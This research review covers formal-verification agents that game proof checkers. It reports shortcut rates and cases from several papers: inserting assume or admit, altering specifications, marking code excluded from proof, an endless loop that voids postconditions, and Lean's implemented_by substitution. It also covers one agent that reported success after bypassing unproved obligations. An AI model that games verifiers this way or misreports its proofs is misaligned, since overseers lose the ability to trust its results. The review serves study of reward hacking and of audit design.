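A model given a fixed specification can't make its task easier by writing a weak one, but it can still skip the proof or change the task. Most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from general-purpose models that researchers prompted to write proofs, usually as coding agents that edit files and run the verifier. The rest comes from small models that researchers fine-tuned on proofs after filtering out shortcuts. These rates can't isolate the effect of rewarding a model for passing the verifier, because the studies don't establish whether developers had trained the general-purpose models that way. A better baseline is the rate at which Qwen models attempted shortcuts before any such training, which is covered with the evidence on penalties.

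According to the Verus project's guide to using language models, cheating "happens a lot when the proof task is difficult", though the guide gives no rate. The common forms it lists include `assume`, `admit`, `external_body`, changing the specification, marking a lemma as an axiom, and changing the program. A text search of the model's additions can find most of these, but reliably detecting a changed specification or program takes a parser. The guide recommends running an integrity audit, which it calls a "cheat checker".

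### Shortcuts on 849 Verus tasks

In *VeruSAGE*, Yang, Neamtu and colleagues (2025) measured how often agents skip the proof. They took 849 functions from eight verified Rust systems, including an operating system and a memory allocator, and removed each function's proof. The resulting files average 947 lines, more than half of them specification. Agents had to restore the proof without changing the specification or the code. The best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 81% of the tasks.

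In the main experiment, agents had a cheat checker to run before they finished. Yang and colleagues also report how often models cheated without it. The second and fourth columns below show their figures, and the other two are estimates based on them.

| Model | Tasks with a shortcut, no checker | Shortcuts as a share of unproved tasks, no checker (estimate) | Tasks with a shortcut, checker available | Accepted proofs that were spurious, no checker (estimate) |
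|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14% | 23–29% | under 1.5% | 21–26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 25–27% | under 1.5% | about 9% |
| GPT-5 | 2% | about 3% | under 1.5% | 5–8% |

The estimates depend on how many tasks each model proved without the checker, which must be inferred from another comparison. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5 proved 26% more tasks with both the checker and Verus's standard library of lemmas than with neither, while Sonnet 4 proved 24% more and Sonnet 4.5 proved 9% more. These could be percentage points or relative increases, so the table gives ranges. The last column also assumes that Verus accepted every file with a shortcut.

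Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts at half the rate of Sonnet 4, and Yang and colleagues call it more honest for that reason. But there is little sign that the two models behaved differently when they couldn't prove a task. A task with a shortcut is always one that the model failed to prove, and Sonnet 4.5 was better at proving things, so it had fewer such tasks. Both models took shortcuts on about a quarter of the tasks they couldn't prove. If the runs without the checker did include the standard library, the shares would be about 39% and 37%.

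GPT-5 took shortcuts on only 3% or 4% of the tasks it couldn't prove, perhaps because it gave up sooner and left the errors in place instead of adding an `assume`. In the main experiment, it averaged 3.7 minutes per task, compared with 9.2 for Sonnet 4, and ran Verus less often. All three models date from 2025, so current rates may be different.

Yang and colleagues publish no raw counts and no breakdown by difficulty. If the rates cover all 849 tasks, 14% is about 119 tasks and 1.5% is about 13. Their evidence for the guide's remark about difficult proofs is indirect. They observed that when shortcuts still occurred with the checker, the models had failed to find a proof and used `assume`, `admit` or an axiom in place of the missing part. Models fail more often on harder tasks, so shortcuts would become more common with difficulty even if models responded to each failure in the same way.

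### A checker worked better than a rule

The prompt in *VeruSAGE* already forbade `assume`, `admit`, unproved lemmas and changes to the specification, apparently including in the runs without the checker. If so, Sonnet 4's cheating rate was still 14% when it was told not to cheat, and fell below 1.5% when it also had a checker that flagged its cheating.

The standard library probably explains some of this drop, if the runs without the checker also lacked the library. With more lemmas to use, the models proved more tasks and had fewer failures to cover up with shortcuts. But if Sonnet 4 had kept taking shortcuts on a quarter of its failures, its rate would have fallen only to about 9%, and Sonnet 4.5's to about 5%. The checker probably caused most of the remaining drop. For GPT-5, the change could be as small as from 2% to 1.4%.

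The low rates count only shortcuts left in finished files. An agent may have inserted an `assume`, run the checker, and then removed it, so the rate of attempts could be much higher. If Yang and colleagues also used the checker to measure cheating, both sets of figures omit any shortcut it can't detect. Checkers can also reject correct proofs, as one based on static analysis sometimes did in a more tightly scripted agent that the team built.

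Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, describes a project that relied on a written rule. Coding agents wrote cryptographic and networking software in SPARK, a subset of the Ada language, and verified it with the GNATprove tool. Early in the work on ML-KEM, an encryption-key agreement standard meant to resist quantum computers, the agent couldn't prove some obligations. It bypassed them with `pragma Assume`, SPARK's equivalent of `assume`, and reported success.

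A human reviewer caught the agent using `pragma Assume` to hide weak code or contracts, and the agent's instructions now forbid this. The agent stopped, but it began marking code in many places as `SPARK_Mode => Off`, which excludes the code from proof. Philipp couldn't ban that setting because some code needs it, such as code that handles network sockets. The project still depends on written instructions and human review to prevent misuse.

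Philipp describes a single case and gives no rate. GNATprove proved 49,280 obligations in the finished collection, but that can't serve as a denominator because Philipp doesn't count the obligations that the agent silenced along the way. Philipp used GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8, and doesn't attribute the episode to either. The episode does show that the count of one banned construct can fall to zero while the agent keeps avoiding proofs in another way.

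### Filters that don't report what they caught

Several projects block shortcuts but don't publish how many they blocked. One is the Vericoding benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues, which Tan later used for reinforcement learning. It has 12,504 tasks: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. Quality checks left 2,334 tasks in Dafny, 2,166 in Verus and 6,368 in Lean. Other accounts disagree about which language the 2,334 figure belongs to because it is both the Verus total before the checks and the Dafny total after them. The breakdowns of these two totals by source are also nearly the same, probably because the team translated many tasks from one language to the other.

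Models in this benchmark fill marked gaps in a file, so they can't edit the specification around the gaps. A script searches the new text for known ways of bypassing the verifier, and then the verifier checks the whole file. A solution must pass both steps. If it fails either one, the model receives the error messages and tries again, usually up to five attempts in total. The prompts name the main constructs to avoid:

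| Language | Bypasses named in the prompts |
|---|---|
| Dafny | `assume`, `{:axiom}` |
| Verus | `assume`, `unimplemented!()` |
| Lean | `sorry`, `admit`, `axiom`, `unsafe`, `Unchecked.cast`, `@[extern]` |

Bursuc and colleagues don't report how many attempts the script rejected. A Lean count would be hard to compare with the others anyway, because the Lean prompts let the model use a temporary `sorry` in early attempts to get feedback on the rest of the proof. They had worried that a model might open a comment in one gap and close it in a later one, which would comment out the specification between them. They report that no model did this, but they give no counts for other shortcuts.

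They also read five randomly chosen successes for each language and source, at most 125 programs in all, and found no cheating that the script missed. If this had been a simple random sample of all the successes, the true rate of missed cheating could be as high as about 2.4%. Faulty tasks were much more common than cheating. Besides the 9% of specifications that were too weak, another 15% were poor translations, so about a quarter of the successes they read proved something other than what the task's original source intended.

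In one Lean task, the program should sort a list and remove duplicates. The specification requires a value to be in the output exactly when it is in the input and occurs once in the output. A model wrote a program that returns the empty list for every input. Nothing occurs once in an empty list, so both sides of the condition are false for every value, and Lean accepted the proof.

Fixed gaps work less well when the task is to annotate an existing program, because invariants and assertions may belong in many places. Models therefore usually rewrite the whole file and can alter the program while doing so. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) shows a case in which a model changed a variable's starting value from `a + 1` to `a`. Dafny may then verify a correct proof about the wrong program. To prevent this, the paper's system uses Dafny's parser to strip the annotations from the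 model's file and requires the remaining code to be identical to the original.

With this guard and other aids, Claude 3.5 Sonnet verified 86% of the 782 programs in DafnyBench. Banerjee and colleagues believe that cheating inflated earlier published scores, which relied on cruder checks, but they don't estimate by how much. Their own results wouldn't show how often the model cheated either, because the published algorithm discards an altered program and asks for another without using up one of the model's ten attempts or recording a failure.

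### Keeping shortcuts out of training data

A missed shortcut does more damage when developers train a model on proofs that it or a similar model wrote, because the next version learns from the shortcut as if it were a proof. AlphaVerus, an early system of this kind, started by translating 247 small Dafny programs into Verus. According to Philipp, AlphaVerus had the same kind of cheating seen with the SPARK agent and used an explicit filter against it.

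*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes VeruSyn, a much larger pipeline. A language model writes Rust programs with their specifications and proofs, Verus checks them, and the accepted ones help train the model for the next round. Two rounds produced 43.2 million programs, and removing duplicates left 14.7 million. Verus accepted 7.7 million of those, and 6.9 million still passed after Verus was updated. VeruSyn's developers used this data to fine-tune a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters.

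They found that smaller models were especially prone to cheating, most often by changing the specification. In one example, the model deleted the keyword `ensures`, which turned the postconditions into preconditions, so the function's proof could assume what it was supposed to establish. To catch such changes, the pipeline parses the program before and after the model adds the proof, computes a fingerprint of each function's specification, and rejects the program if any fingerprint has changed. It also rejects the program if the model has added `assume`, `admit` or similar constructs.

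Another trick contained no assumption and left the specification alone. Just before returning its result, the function entered an endless loop:

```rust
loop {
    assert(true);
}
result
```

At that time, Verus didn't require loops to end. Postconditions apply only when a function returns, and this one never does, so Verus had nothing to prove about the result. Verus now requires a `decreases` clause on loops, which names a quantity that shrinks with every pass, to prove that the loop ends. The drop from 7.7 million programs to 6.9 million doesn't measure how common the trick was, because the update also removed programs that failed for other reasons.

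VeruSyn's developers report that without filtering, the model tends to cheat more and more. This is plausible, but they give no rates. Their ablations, which remove one ingredient at a time to measure its effect, tested parts of the training data but not the filter. For example, removing the logs of Sonnet 4.5 working through harder proofs lowered the share of *VeruSAGE* tasks solved within 100 attempts from 39% to 15%, a large drop that doesn't measure how often the model takes shortcuts.

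The filter can also miss weak specifications. VeruSyn's model writes the original specifications, so some of the 6.9 million programs could have correct proofs that establish very little.

VeruSyn justifies sampling up to 600 proofs per task in its evaluation on the grounds that Verus identifies correct proofs without false positives. Its own examples of cheating show that this is true only if something else screens the submissions. The paper defines a task as solved when Verus accepts a proof, without mentioning the cheat checker. If the checker didn't run during the evaluation, the model had up to 600 chances per task to get a shortcut accepted.

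### Rejected proofs in Lean, and what counts as cheating

Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) do publish a count in *Vero*. They converted 43 software projects from Python, Dafny, Verus and Coq into Lean repositories with 2,705 specifications in total. In one mode, agents had to prove that existing code met the specifications, and in the other they also had to write the code. The agents were GPT-5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, and each had 90 minutes per repository. The strongest, GPT-5.5 at the higher effort level, completed 27 of the 43 repositories when it wrote both code and proofs.

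The grader copies only the parts that the agent was allowed to edit into a fresh repository, which discards any change to a specification. It then runs `#print axioms` on each proof. It marks a proof that depends on `sorry` as unfinished and rejects a proof that depends on any other axiom outside Lean's three standard ones.

The axiom check rejected 368 results, or 1.7% of the 21,640 possible across four agent configurations in two modes. About 14,200 results passed, according to the paper's results table, so the rejected ones were about 2.5% of those that would have counted as successes without the check.

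Ye and colleagues also report that, at the higher effort level, the grader rejected as cheating 14% of the specifications that GPT-5.5 had failed to prove. That is just under 2% of all the specifications, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 1.7%.

Most of the 368 rejections involve `native_decide`, a Lean tactic that settles a calculation by running compiled code. In a repository for Base58, a way of writing binary data as text, GPT-5.5 used it to check that converting each of 58 digits to a character and back gives the same digit. The statement is true, and Ye and colleagues accept the tactic as legitimate Lean, so a team that trusted the compiler would report far fewer rejections.

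Rejections can also outnumber an agent's uses of `native_decide`. Agents in *Vero* usually build a library of lemmas that many proofs share, so one use of the tactic in a shared lemma can disqualify several specifications. In the Base58 repository, 28 of 53 specifications failed because of `native_decide`.

Claude Opus 4.8 had only 21 rejections for axioms when it wrote both code and proofs, and none when it wrote only proofs. This is weak evidence that it was more careful, because when it wrote both, it left 1,074 specifications with no proof at all and so had no chance to take a shortcut in them. Those proofs were missing mostly because it started writing proofs late and ran out of time.

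Some shortcuts leave no suspicious axiom. During development, Ye and colleagues found one in a repository for shortest paths in a network. In simplified form, it looked like this:

```lean
open Classical in
@[implemented_by bellmanFord]
def minCost (g : Graph) (s t : Node) : Nat :=
  if h : ∃ c, IsMinCost g s t c then Classical.choose h else 0
```

The definition of `minCost` amounts to "whatever number satisfies the specification", so proving that it meets the specification is trivial and needs only the standard axioms. But the definition gives no method for finding that number, so the `implemented_by` line makes Lean run a different function, `bellmanFord`, when the program executes, and nobody has proved anything about `bellmanFord`.

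The substituted algorithm worked in this case, and its output matched the reference program's on 20,440 generated networks. Neither tests nor stronger specifications could have exposed the substitution, because the agent would copy any stronger specification into the definition. The grader now rejects `implemented_by` anywhere in the agent's implementation code. Ye and colleagues don't report how often agents tried it.

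Ye and colleagues are more lenient when an agent simplifies the program, and count the result as a valid solution because the task asked for an implementation. In five cases, an agent that was free to write its own code replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a slower, simpler one that met the same specifications. The agents proved all 250 specifications in those cases, compared with 201 when they had to use the original code. The Verus guide lists the same kind of change as cheating because its tasks ask for a proof about existing code, and the guard in *DafnyPro* would reject it too.

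### Letting the agent report a faulty specification

Changing the specification is sometimes right. Yang and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a file with ten lemmas that the developers of the Atmosphere operating system had not yet proved. It produced a fully verified file and pointed out five specifications that needed changing. Human experts agreed with all five.

One of these lemmas stated that the first element of a sequence doesn't occur in the rest of it. This is false for [1, 1]. After several failed proofs, the agent noticed the counterexample and added the condition that the sequence has no duplicates. An integrity audit would flag that condition as a weakened specification, even though the original lemma had no valid proof. An agent that can't report such a problem can only fail or cheat. In the episode from Ma and colleagues, a model cheated by using an unchecked assumption to satisfy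 an impossible specification.

*Vero* gives agents a formal way to report the problem. Each specification *S* is a statement about an arbitrary implementation, so an agent can try to prove that none satisfies it:

¬∃ *impl*, *S*(*impl*)

An agent can also prove that several specifications contradict each other, even if each is satisfiable alone. For example, one might require a function to return 0 for an empty list while another requires 1. When the agent has to work with existing code, it can instead prove that the code violates at least one specification. Lean checks these proofs, so an agent can't excuse a failure by asserting that the task was impossible.

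Ye and colleagues used this option while building the benchmark and found several errors that human reviewers had missed. They didn't test whether agents that have the option take fewer shortcuts. Such a test would be useful because it would separate cheating on impossible tasks from cheating on hard but possible ones.

The option can't expose a specification that is too weak, because a weak specification is easy to satisfy. In Philipp's project, the agent swapped two fields in the formula that derives encryption keys for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. GNATprove still proved every obligation because nobody had specified the formula, and the opening handshake appeared to work. The error showed up when the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

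## Does penalising shortcuts during training make them rarer?

Agents in *VeruSAGE* took shortcuts even though the prompt forbade them. Developers who train a model can go further and lower its reward whenever it takes one. Tan's first Dafny run gave detected shortcuts no reward, and SpecRL does the same for vacuous clauses. Ma and colleagues gave detected shortcuts a negative reward and tracked how often submissions failed their audit during training. The failure rate fell to almost zero in the largest model, but their experiments don't show how much of the drop the penalty caused.

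### The tasks

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen models with 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 35 billion parameters on two kinds of task. In annotation repair, the model receives a correct program with its specification and writes the missing proof annotations. In code generation, it receives only the specification and writes both the program and the proof. The model works as an agent for up to 20 turns, during which it can run the verifier and the program and submit any number of times.

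The tasks come from DafnyBench and *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark by an overlapping team. *SWE-Proof* turns 500 real issues from Python projects into verification tasks, each with a formal model of the behaviour that the fix should produce. Here, the formal models are written for Nagini, a verifier for Python. The specifications have a median length of 117 lines, compared with 16 in DafnyBench, and the AI model has to reproduce them in every submission.

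### The two halves of the audit

The first half of the integrity audit checks the specification. It extracts the preconditions, postconditions, termination measures, signatures and type definitions from the submission and compares them with the originals. The content must match exactly, though the model may reformat the text or reorder independent clauses. In annotation repair, the audit also rejects any change to the executable code.

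The second half is a proof check, which looks for constructs that make the verifier accept something unproved. These include assumptions, axioms, lemmas without proofs, and directives that exclude code from verification. The check ignores any that were already in the task's file.

The model can also run the audit on a draft before submitting. The published rates count only submissions, so they exclude shortcuts the model removes from its drafts.

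### How the score ranks a shortcut

Each submission gets a score made up of four parts:

- the obligation ratio Ω, between 0 and 1
- minus 1 if the audit finds an altered specification or program
- minus 3 if the proof check fails
- plus 2 if the program verifies soundly

The obligation ratio, Ω, gives partial credit. Before the model starts, Ma and colleagues count how many obligations of each kind, such as postconditions or array-bounds checks, the task requires. Ω is a weighted average, across these kinds, of the share of required obligations for which the verifier reports no failure. Because the counts are fixed, a model gains nothing by adding easy obligations of its own, such as `invariant true`.

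The `IndexOf` method shows how this works. Suppose its three postconditions are the only obligations that count:

| Submission | Ω | Penalty | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof: the correct loop with both invariants | 1 | 0 | +2 | 3 |
| Honest partial proof: the same loop without the second invariant | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Altered specification: third postcondition deleted, `n := xs.Length;` | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
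| No submission at all | – | – | – | −1.5 |
| Inserted assumption: `assume {:axiom} false;` | 1 | −3 | 0 | −2 |

In the second row, Dafny can prove two of the three postconditions but not that the key is absent from earlier positions. In the third row, Dafny accepts the program, but the program gets no bonus because its specification was altered. The printed formula is ambiguous about this, because it adds the bonus when the program verifies with its "proof intact", and deleting a postcondition arguably leaves the proof intact. But in a logged episode, a submission that verified after destroying the specification had an obligation ratio of 0.4 and scored −0.6, which shows that it got no bonus.

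Ma and colleagues score inserted assumptions lower than never submitting, but they score altered specifications higher. An altered specification gets between −1 and 0, and can tie with an honest program that doesn't compile. Their description of never submitting as worse than any genuine attempt and better than any dishonest one is therefore wrong about altered specifications.

A penalty's effect on training depends on how the shortcut's score compares with the others in its group. In the earlier hypothetical group, the model made eight attempts at a problem that was too hard for it, and one attempt contained `assume false`. With a plain verifier reward, that shortcut got an advantage of +2.6. If the seven honest attempts instead earn 0.5 each for partial proofs and the shortcut earns −2, the mean is 0.19 and the standard deviation is 0.83. The shortcut's advantage becomes −2.6, and each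 honest attempt gets +0.4. Any other score below 0.5 would have given the shortcut the same −2.6, because the method rescales the scores. But if the shortcut and the honest failures had all scored zero, every advantage would have been zero, and training on this group would not have discouraged the shortcut.

The penalty is weaker than the table suggests, though, because an episode's reward depends on its best submission. A model that submits `assume false` loses nothing if it then submits a genuine partial proof that scores 0.67. If that episode scores higher than the others in its group, training reinforces everything the model wrote in it, including the shortcut. The full penalty applies only when the model submits nothing better in the episode.

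Penalties can also teach a model the wrong behaviour. Before Ma and colleagues added the −1.5 penalty for submitting nothing, models increasingly stopped submitting anything in the first 20 steps, because most early attempts scored near zero and submitting nothing carried no penalty. They also tried a training method in which a second component learns to predict the reward. It learned to predict the penalties much better than the partial credit, since penalties are easy to spot from a program's surface features. The training reward rose while the share of held-out tasks verified fell, because the model was learning to avoid penalties more than to write proofs.

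### How far the rates fell

At the start of training on DafnyBench, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on the model's size. The rate fell in every DafnyBench run and reached almost zero for the 35B model on both tasks. On SWE-Proof code generation, the 35B model ended at 0.4%. Ma and colleagues plot the decline for the smaller models but don't state where each one ended.

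These are attempt rates. The next table gives the share of held-out tasks on which the final submission passed both the verifier and the audit. "After" means the checkpoint that scored best on those same tasks, which makes the results look slightly better than they are.

| Benchmark and model | Repair: before | Repair: after | Code generation: before | Code generation: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
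| DafnyBench, 1.7B | 10.5% | 22.6% | 13.9% | 27.0% |
| DafnyBench, 4B | 26.6% | 51.6% | 43.4% | 52.5% |
| DafnyBench, 8B | 38.7% | 53.2% | 43.4% | 53.3% |
| DafnyBench, 14B | 36.3% | 51.6% | 41.8% | 50.0% |
| DafnyBench, 35B | 67.4% | 76.7% | 66.1% | 93.5% |
| SWE-Proof, 35B | 3.1% | 68.8% | 56.3% | 100.0% |

The models passed the verifier more often and failed the audit less often, so the penalty didn't simply make them more cautious. Some of the improvement may come from the audit itself, since a model that stops altering specifications no longer disqualifies programs that would otherwise count.

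The perfect score on SWE-Proof probably comes from fewer tasks than it seems to. Ma and colleagues describe held-out sets of 58 repair tasks and 109 code-generation tasks, but no whole number of tasks out of 58 gives 3.1% or 68.8%, and none out of 109 gives 56.3%. All four SWE-Proof figures are possible with 32 tasks. A model that solves 32 out of 32 could still have a true failure rate of up to about 9%.

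The 35B model's audit-failure rate stayed low in a further experiment, where it had to write a patch for the real Python project alongside the Nagini program. In one run it had help from a second model trained to write annotations, and in another it did not. The median audit-failure rates in the two runs were 0.8% and 0.4% of training submissions, and 0.0% of held-out submissions. No submission failed the proof check, so all the failures were of the other kind. Both runs started from models that had already trained with the audit, so these figures show that the behaviour stayed rare, not that it fell further. The gap between training and held-out rates is consistent with random sampling during training, since evaluation uses only the model's most likely output.

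### Were the early failures attempts to cheat?

Ma and colleagues describe the initial 10–45% as the rate at which an untrained model rewrites a contract it was told to leave alone. It is therefore the best available baseline for how often these Qwen models altered specifications or inserted assumptions before training with this reward. But the episodes included in the paper suggest many of the failures were careless editing.

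In one repair task, the model replaced a `for` loop with a `while` loop, which broke the rule against changing the code but made the task no easier. Two turns later it submitted an essentially empty file, which Dafny accepted because there was nothing to prove. On the next turn it restored the original program and proved it properly. In another episode, the audit rejected four of the 18 submissions. In at least one of them, the model had pasted its own reasoning into the program, so Dafny couldn't parse it.

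Careless errors still matter for training. With a verifier-only reward, the empty file would have earned full marks, and the model could have learned to submit empty files without trying to cheat. But because the starting rate includes careless errors, it is a poor measure of how often the model was trying to avoid the proof, and the fall could partly reflect better copying. Over the same period, the average response in DafnyBench code generation shrank from about 3,950 tokens to about 1,300, as the model stopped restating the specification and narrating its plans.

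Greater skill at proving can't explain the decline in audit failures when the 35B model repaired annotations on DafnyBench, because its success rate hardly changed between the first and last quarters of training. Its first submission verified in 46.8% of held-out episodes early on and 42.9% later. It recovered from a failed first submission in 42.9% of cases early on and 47.2% later, so about 70% of episodes ended with a verified program in both periods. The model had as many failures to cover up as before, yet audit failures fell to almost zero. The remaining explanations are the penalty, better copying, or both.

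Ma and colleagues could probably distinguish between these explanations without training anything new. They logged the text and audit result of every submission, so they could count inserted assumptions, weakened clauses and damaged files separately. A large fall in the first two would be much stronger evidence that the penalty works.

### An assumption on an impossible task

The episode mentioned earlier, in which no program could satisfy the specification, contains a clear shortcut. At step 20 of a 35B run, a DafnyBench task included a method that had to return a whole number whose square lies strictly between two inputs. For some permitted inputs, such as 4 and 8, no such number exists. The model found this, inserted `assume false`, and added a comment that the assumption was there to acknowledge the problem. Dafny reported success. The submission scored −3, which includes another point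 lost for leaving out an unrelated method.

On its next turn, the model considered whether the rule covered only `assume false`, which might let a differently worded assumption pass. It also noted that assuming something untrue is generally unsound. It reached the length limit before submitting anything else. Ma and colleagues describe the audit as covering every kind of unchecked assumption, so a reworded version should have failed too. They penalise only what a model submits, never reasoning like this, because earlier research found that penalising such reasoning teaches models to hide it.

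The model could have finished the task another way, and the audit would probably have allowed it. In the printed file, the impossible method has no body and no marker indicating that one is needed. Dafny assumes that the contract of a method without a body holds, and the audit ignores unproved declarations that were already in the file. The model could have left that method alone, called it from the next one to "prove" that 1 equals 2, as the task required, and earned the full bonus. A ban on new assumptions doesn't prevent this, because the false assumption is already in the task.

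### The missing comparison

Ma and colleagues report no otherwise identical run without the audit, so its contribution can't be isolated. The closest comparison is a run with a binary reward, in which a submission earns 1 if it verifies and passes the audit, and 0 otherwise. The 35B model trained this way verified 75.2% of DafnyBench repair tasks and 71.0% of code-generation tasks, compared with 76.7% and 93.5% under the full score. Because the binary reward also depends on the audit, this comparison can't show what happens when shortcuts earn reward.

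In the binary run, a shortcut received the same reward as an honest failure, while in the main run it usually received less. Comparing the two runs' audit-failure rates would suggest whether ranking shortcuts below honest failures works better than merely not rewarding them, but Ma and colleagues don't report the rate for the binary run.

Some evidence from Lean partly fills this gap. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a 560-billion-parameter prover from the Chinese company Meituan. Its developers began reinforcement learning without an adequate check for cheating, and the pass rate surged near step 80. They fixed the reward with a legality check that parses each proof and compares its theorem with the original, and cheating subsided after training resumed. This is a before-and-after comparison in one model, so other changes could have contributed. It is still better evidence than Ma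 and colleagues have that a model stops taking shortcuts once they are no longer rewarded.

### What a near-zero rate can hide

The audit's specification check gives more assurance than its proof check. The specification check compares the submission with a known correct answer, so it should catch any change to the parts it covers. The proof check finds only the constructs on its list, so a rate near zero means only that the model almost never used those constructs. It would miss a trick like VeruSyn's endless loop, which uses none of them.

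Lean's axiom checks are safer because they allow only a short list of axioms, so nobody has to foresee every bad one. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using the strictest available verification in training rewards because they expect provers to exploit any loophole that raises the reward.

The partial credit also has a loophole, which shows up in another printed episode. The task was to find two numbers in an array that add up to a target. The model's first program used a method that works only on sorted arrays, but this array wasn't necessarily sorted. One of its loop invariants required `i < j` at all times, although the loop was supposed to stop when `i < j` became false. Dafny reported that it couldn't prove the invariants, but it still assumed them when checking the code after the loop, where the contradiction made every postcondition provable.

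In code generation, Ω counts only the obligations in the specification, so the failed invariants didn't lower the score and the wrong program got an obligation ratio of 1. A later submission with a correct search but no invariants got 0.67. The false invariant had the same effect as an `assume`, yet it passed the audit. Dafny rejected the program as a whole, so this trick can't produce a spurious pass. But on a problem where every attempt fails, training would favour the wrong program over the one with the correct search.

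The audit also can't detect when a model exploits a weak specification, so the 93.5% on DafnyBench code generation may include such cases. Only 43% of DafnyBench's specifications passed the strict test in *VeriEquivBench*, and some of the rest probably allow programs that don't do the intended job.

SWE-Proof should be harder to exploit. Ma, Mikek and colleagues required the original faulty code to fail verification, checked that most small changes to the correct code also failed, and had language models try to write wrong programs that would pass. Some specifications are still loose. For example, renaming a model in the web framework Django may require changes to several database tables, but the specification only requires the list of operations to be empty if the table's name stays the same and non-empty if it changes. A program that returned one fixed operation whenever the name changed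 would pass, even if it ignored the related tables. The trained model instead wrote an operation for each related table.

The patch experiment includes an outside check, because Ma and colleagues graded each patch with the project's own hidden tests. In the run with the second model's help, the share of held-out issues resolved rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. At the last checkpoint, 87.2% of the Nagini programs verified, so at least 16 of the 109 episodes combined a verified program with a patch that failed the tests. Each of those could be a spurious pass, or the model could have written a correct Nagini program and then made a mistake in the patch. Distinguishing the two would require comparing each verified program with its patch and the original issue.

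## Do longer training and larger models make shortcuts more common?

Ma and colleagues saw audit failures fall at all five model sizes, but their audit kept most shortcuts from earning a reward. Isolating the effects of training length and model size requires training a model while shortcuts still earn a reward. Prover developers try to avoid this, so studies of provers rarely vary either factor under those conditions, and the most detailed Lean case happened by accident.

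Most of the other evidence comes from small experiments with arithmetic puzzles, logic problems and ordinary code. The researchers usually left a loophole deliberately, and in the cleanest experiments they could compute the true answers. None of these models is a theorem prover, but the training is much the same, so the direction of an effect may well carry over to Lean or Dafny. The rates probably won't, because many of these loopholes are much easier to find than a bug in Lean.

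### Training length

*LongCat-Flash-Prover*'s developers repaired the reward after the pass rate surged near step 80. The original reward had let the model edit everything around the target theorem, including the definitions and helper lemmas. After restarting from step 80, they tested a checkpoint from each version of the run on the same 1,024 training problems.

| Checkpoint | Passed the original check | Also passed the repaired check | Spurious-pass rate |
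|---|---|---|---|
| Step 100, loophole open throughout | 999 | 286 | 71% |
| Step 96, loophole closed from step 80 | 702 | 499 | 29% |

The two checkpoints share their first 80 training steps, so the difference arose in 20 steps or fewer. The model with the open loophole also wrote far fewer valid proofs, which suggests that shortcuts were replacing valid proofs as well as failed attempts. The remaining 29% may come from behavior learned before step 80 that the repaired reward had not yet removed.

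*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) sets up a similar comparison on purpose. Its tasks describe some trains, label each one eastbound or westbound, and ask for a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The checker tests only whether the answer gives the right label to each train in the task, so a model can skip the rule and list the eastbound trains by name. To catch this, a stricter check renames all the trains and cars and tries the same answer again, which makes a list of the old names fail while a real rule still works.

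Researchers trained two copies of OLMo-3 7B, an open model, for about 500 steps each, one with the weak checker and one with the strict checker. In the weak-checker run, the two checkers gave similar scores until about step 250, so stopping at step 200 would have revealed almost no shortcuts. The weak checker's score then kept climbing while the strict checker's levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the strict-checker run, the gap stayed near zero.

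Comparisons of finished models also suggest that more reinforcement learning makes shortcuts more common. Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts from OLMo-3 32B on 1,000 tasks, but 13 from OLMo-3.1 32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning for longer. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning, cheated much more than its sibling model DeepSeek-V3 on identical tasks.

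Longer training doesn't always increase cheating, though. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), extending coding runs from 400 to 800 steps left the cheating rate almost unchanged. The problems in those runs were easy enough that the model could earn plenty of reward without cheating.

The number of steps is also hard to compare between runs. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 coding runs with two small Qwen3 models and looked for the first step at which at least half of a model's attempts cheated. The same starting model could reach that point at very different times, depending on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts at each. It got there sooner with more attempts per problem, and also when the problems went from easy to hard. Reordering the same problems made runs last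 about twice as long before cheating took over.

The evidence therefore shows that shortcuts become more common with longer training, as long as they earn reward and the model can find them. The increase can come late and suddenly, and it can level off.

### Contaminated training data

Before reinforcement learning, developers often fine-tune a model on solutions written by a stronger one. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a few of those solutions are cheats. In its arithmetic puzzle, the model must combine given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. For example, with 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57, one answer is 83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10.

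The model receives a solution file and a test file, returns edited versions of both, and is rewarded if the test passes. It can cheat by changing the target to a number it can reach, which is much like weakening a specification. It can also rewrite the test so that it always passes. This second method has no close counterpart in most Lean or Dafny training, where the model can't edit the verifier. Khalifa and colleagues measured cheating by checking each answer against the original puzzle, and the result of this check didn't affect the reward.

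The researchers trained eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With reinforcement learning alone, only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the test. In about 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, o4-mini had cheated without being asked to. The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated at first, but during reinforcement learning Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B came to cheat on 80–90% of attempts. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96%.

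To confirm the cause, Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheats from the fine-tuning data and trained Qwen2.5-7B again. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly.

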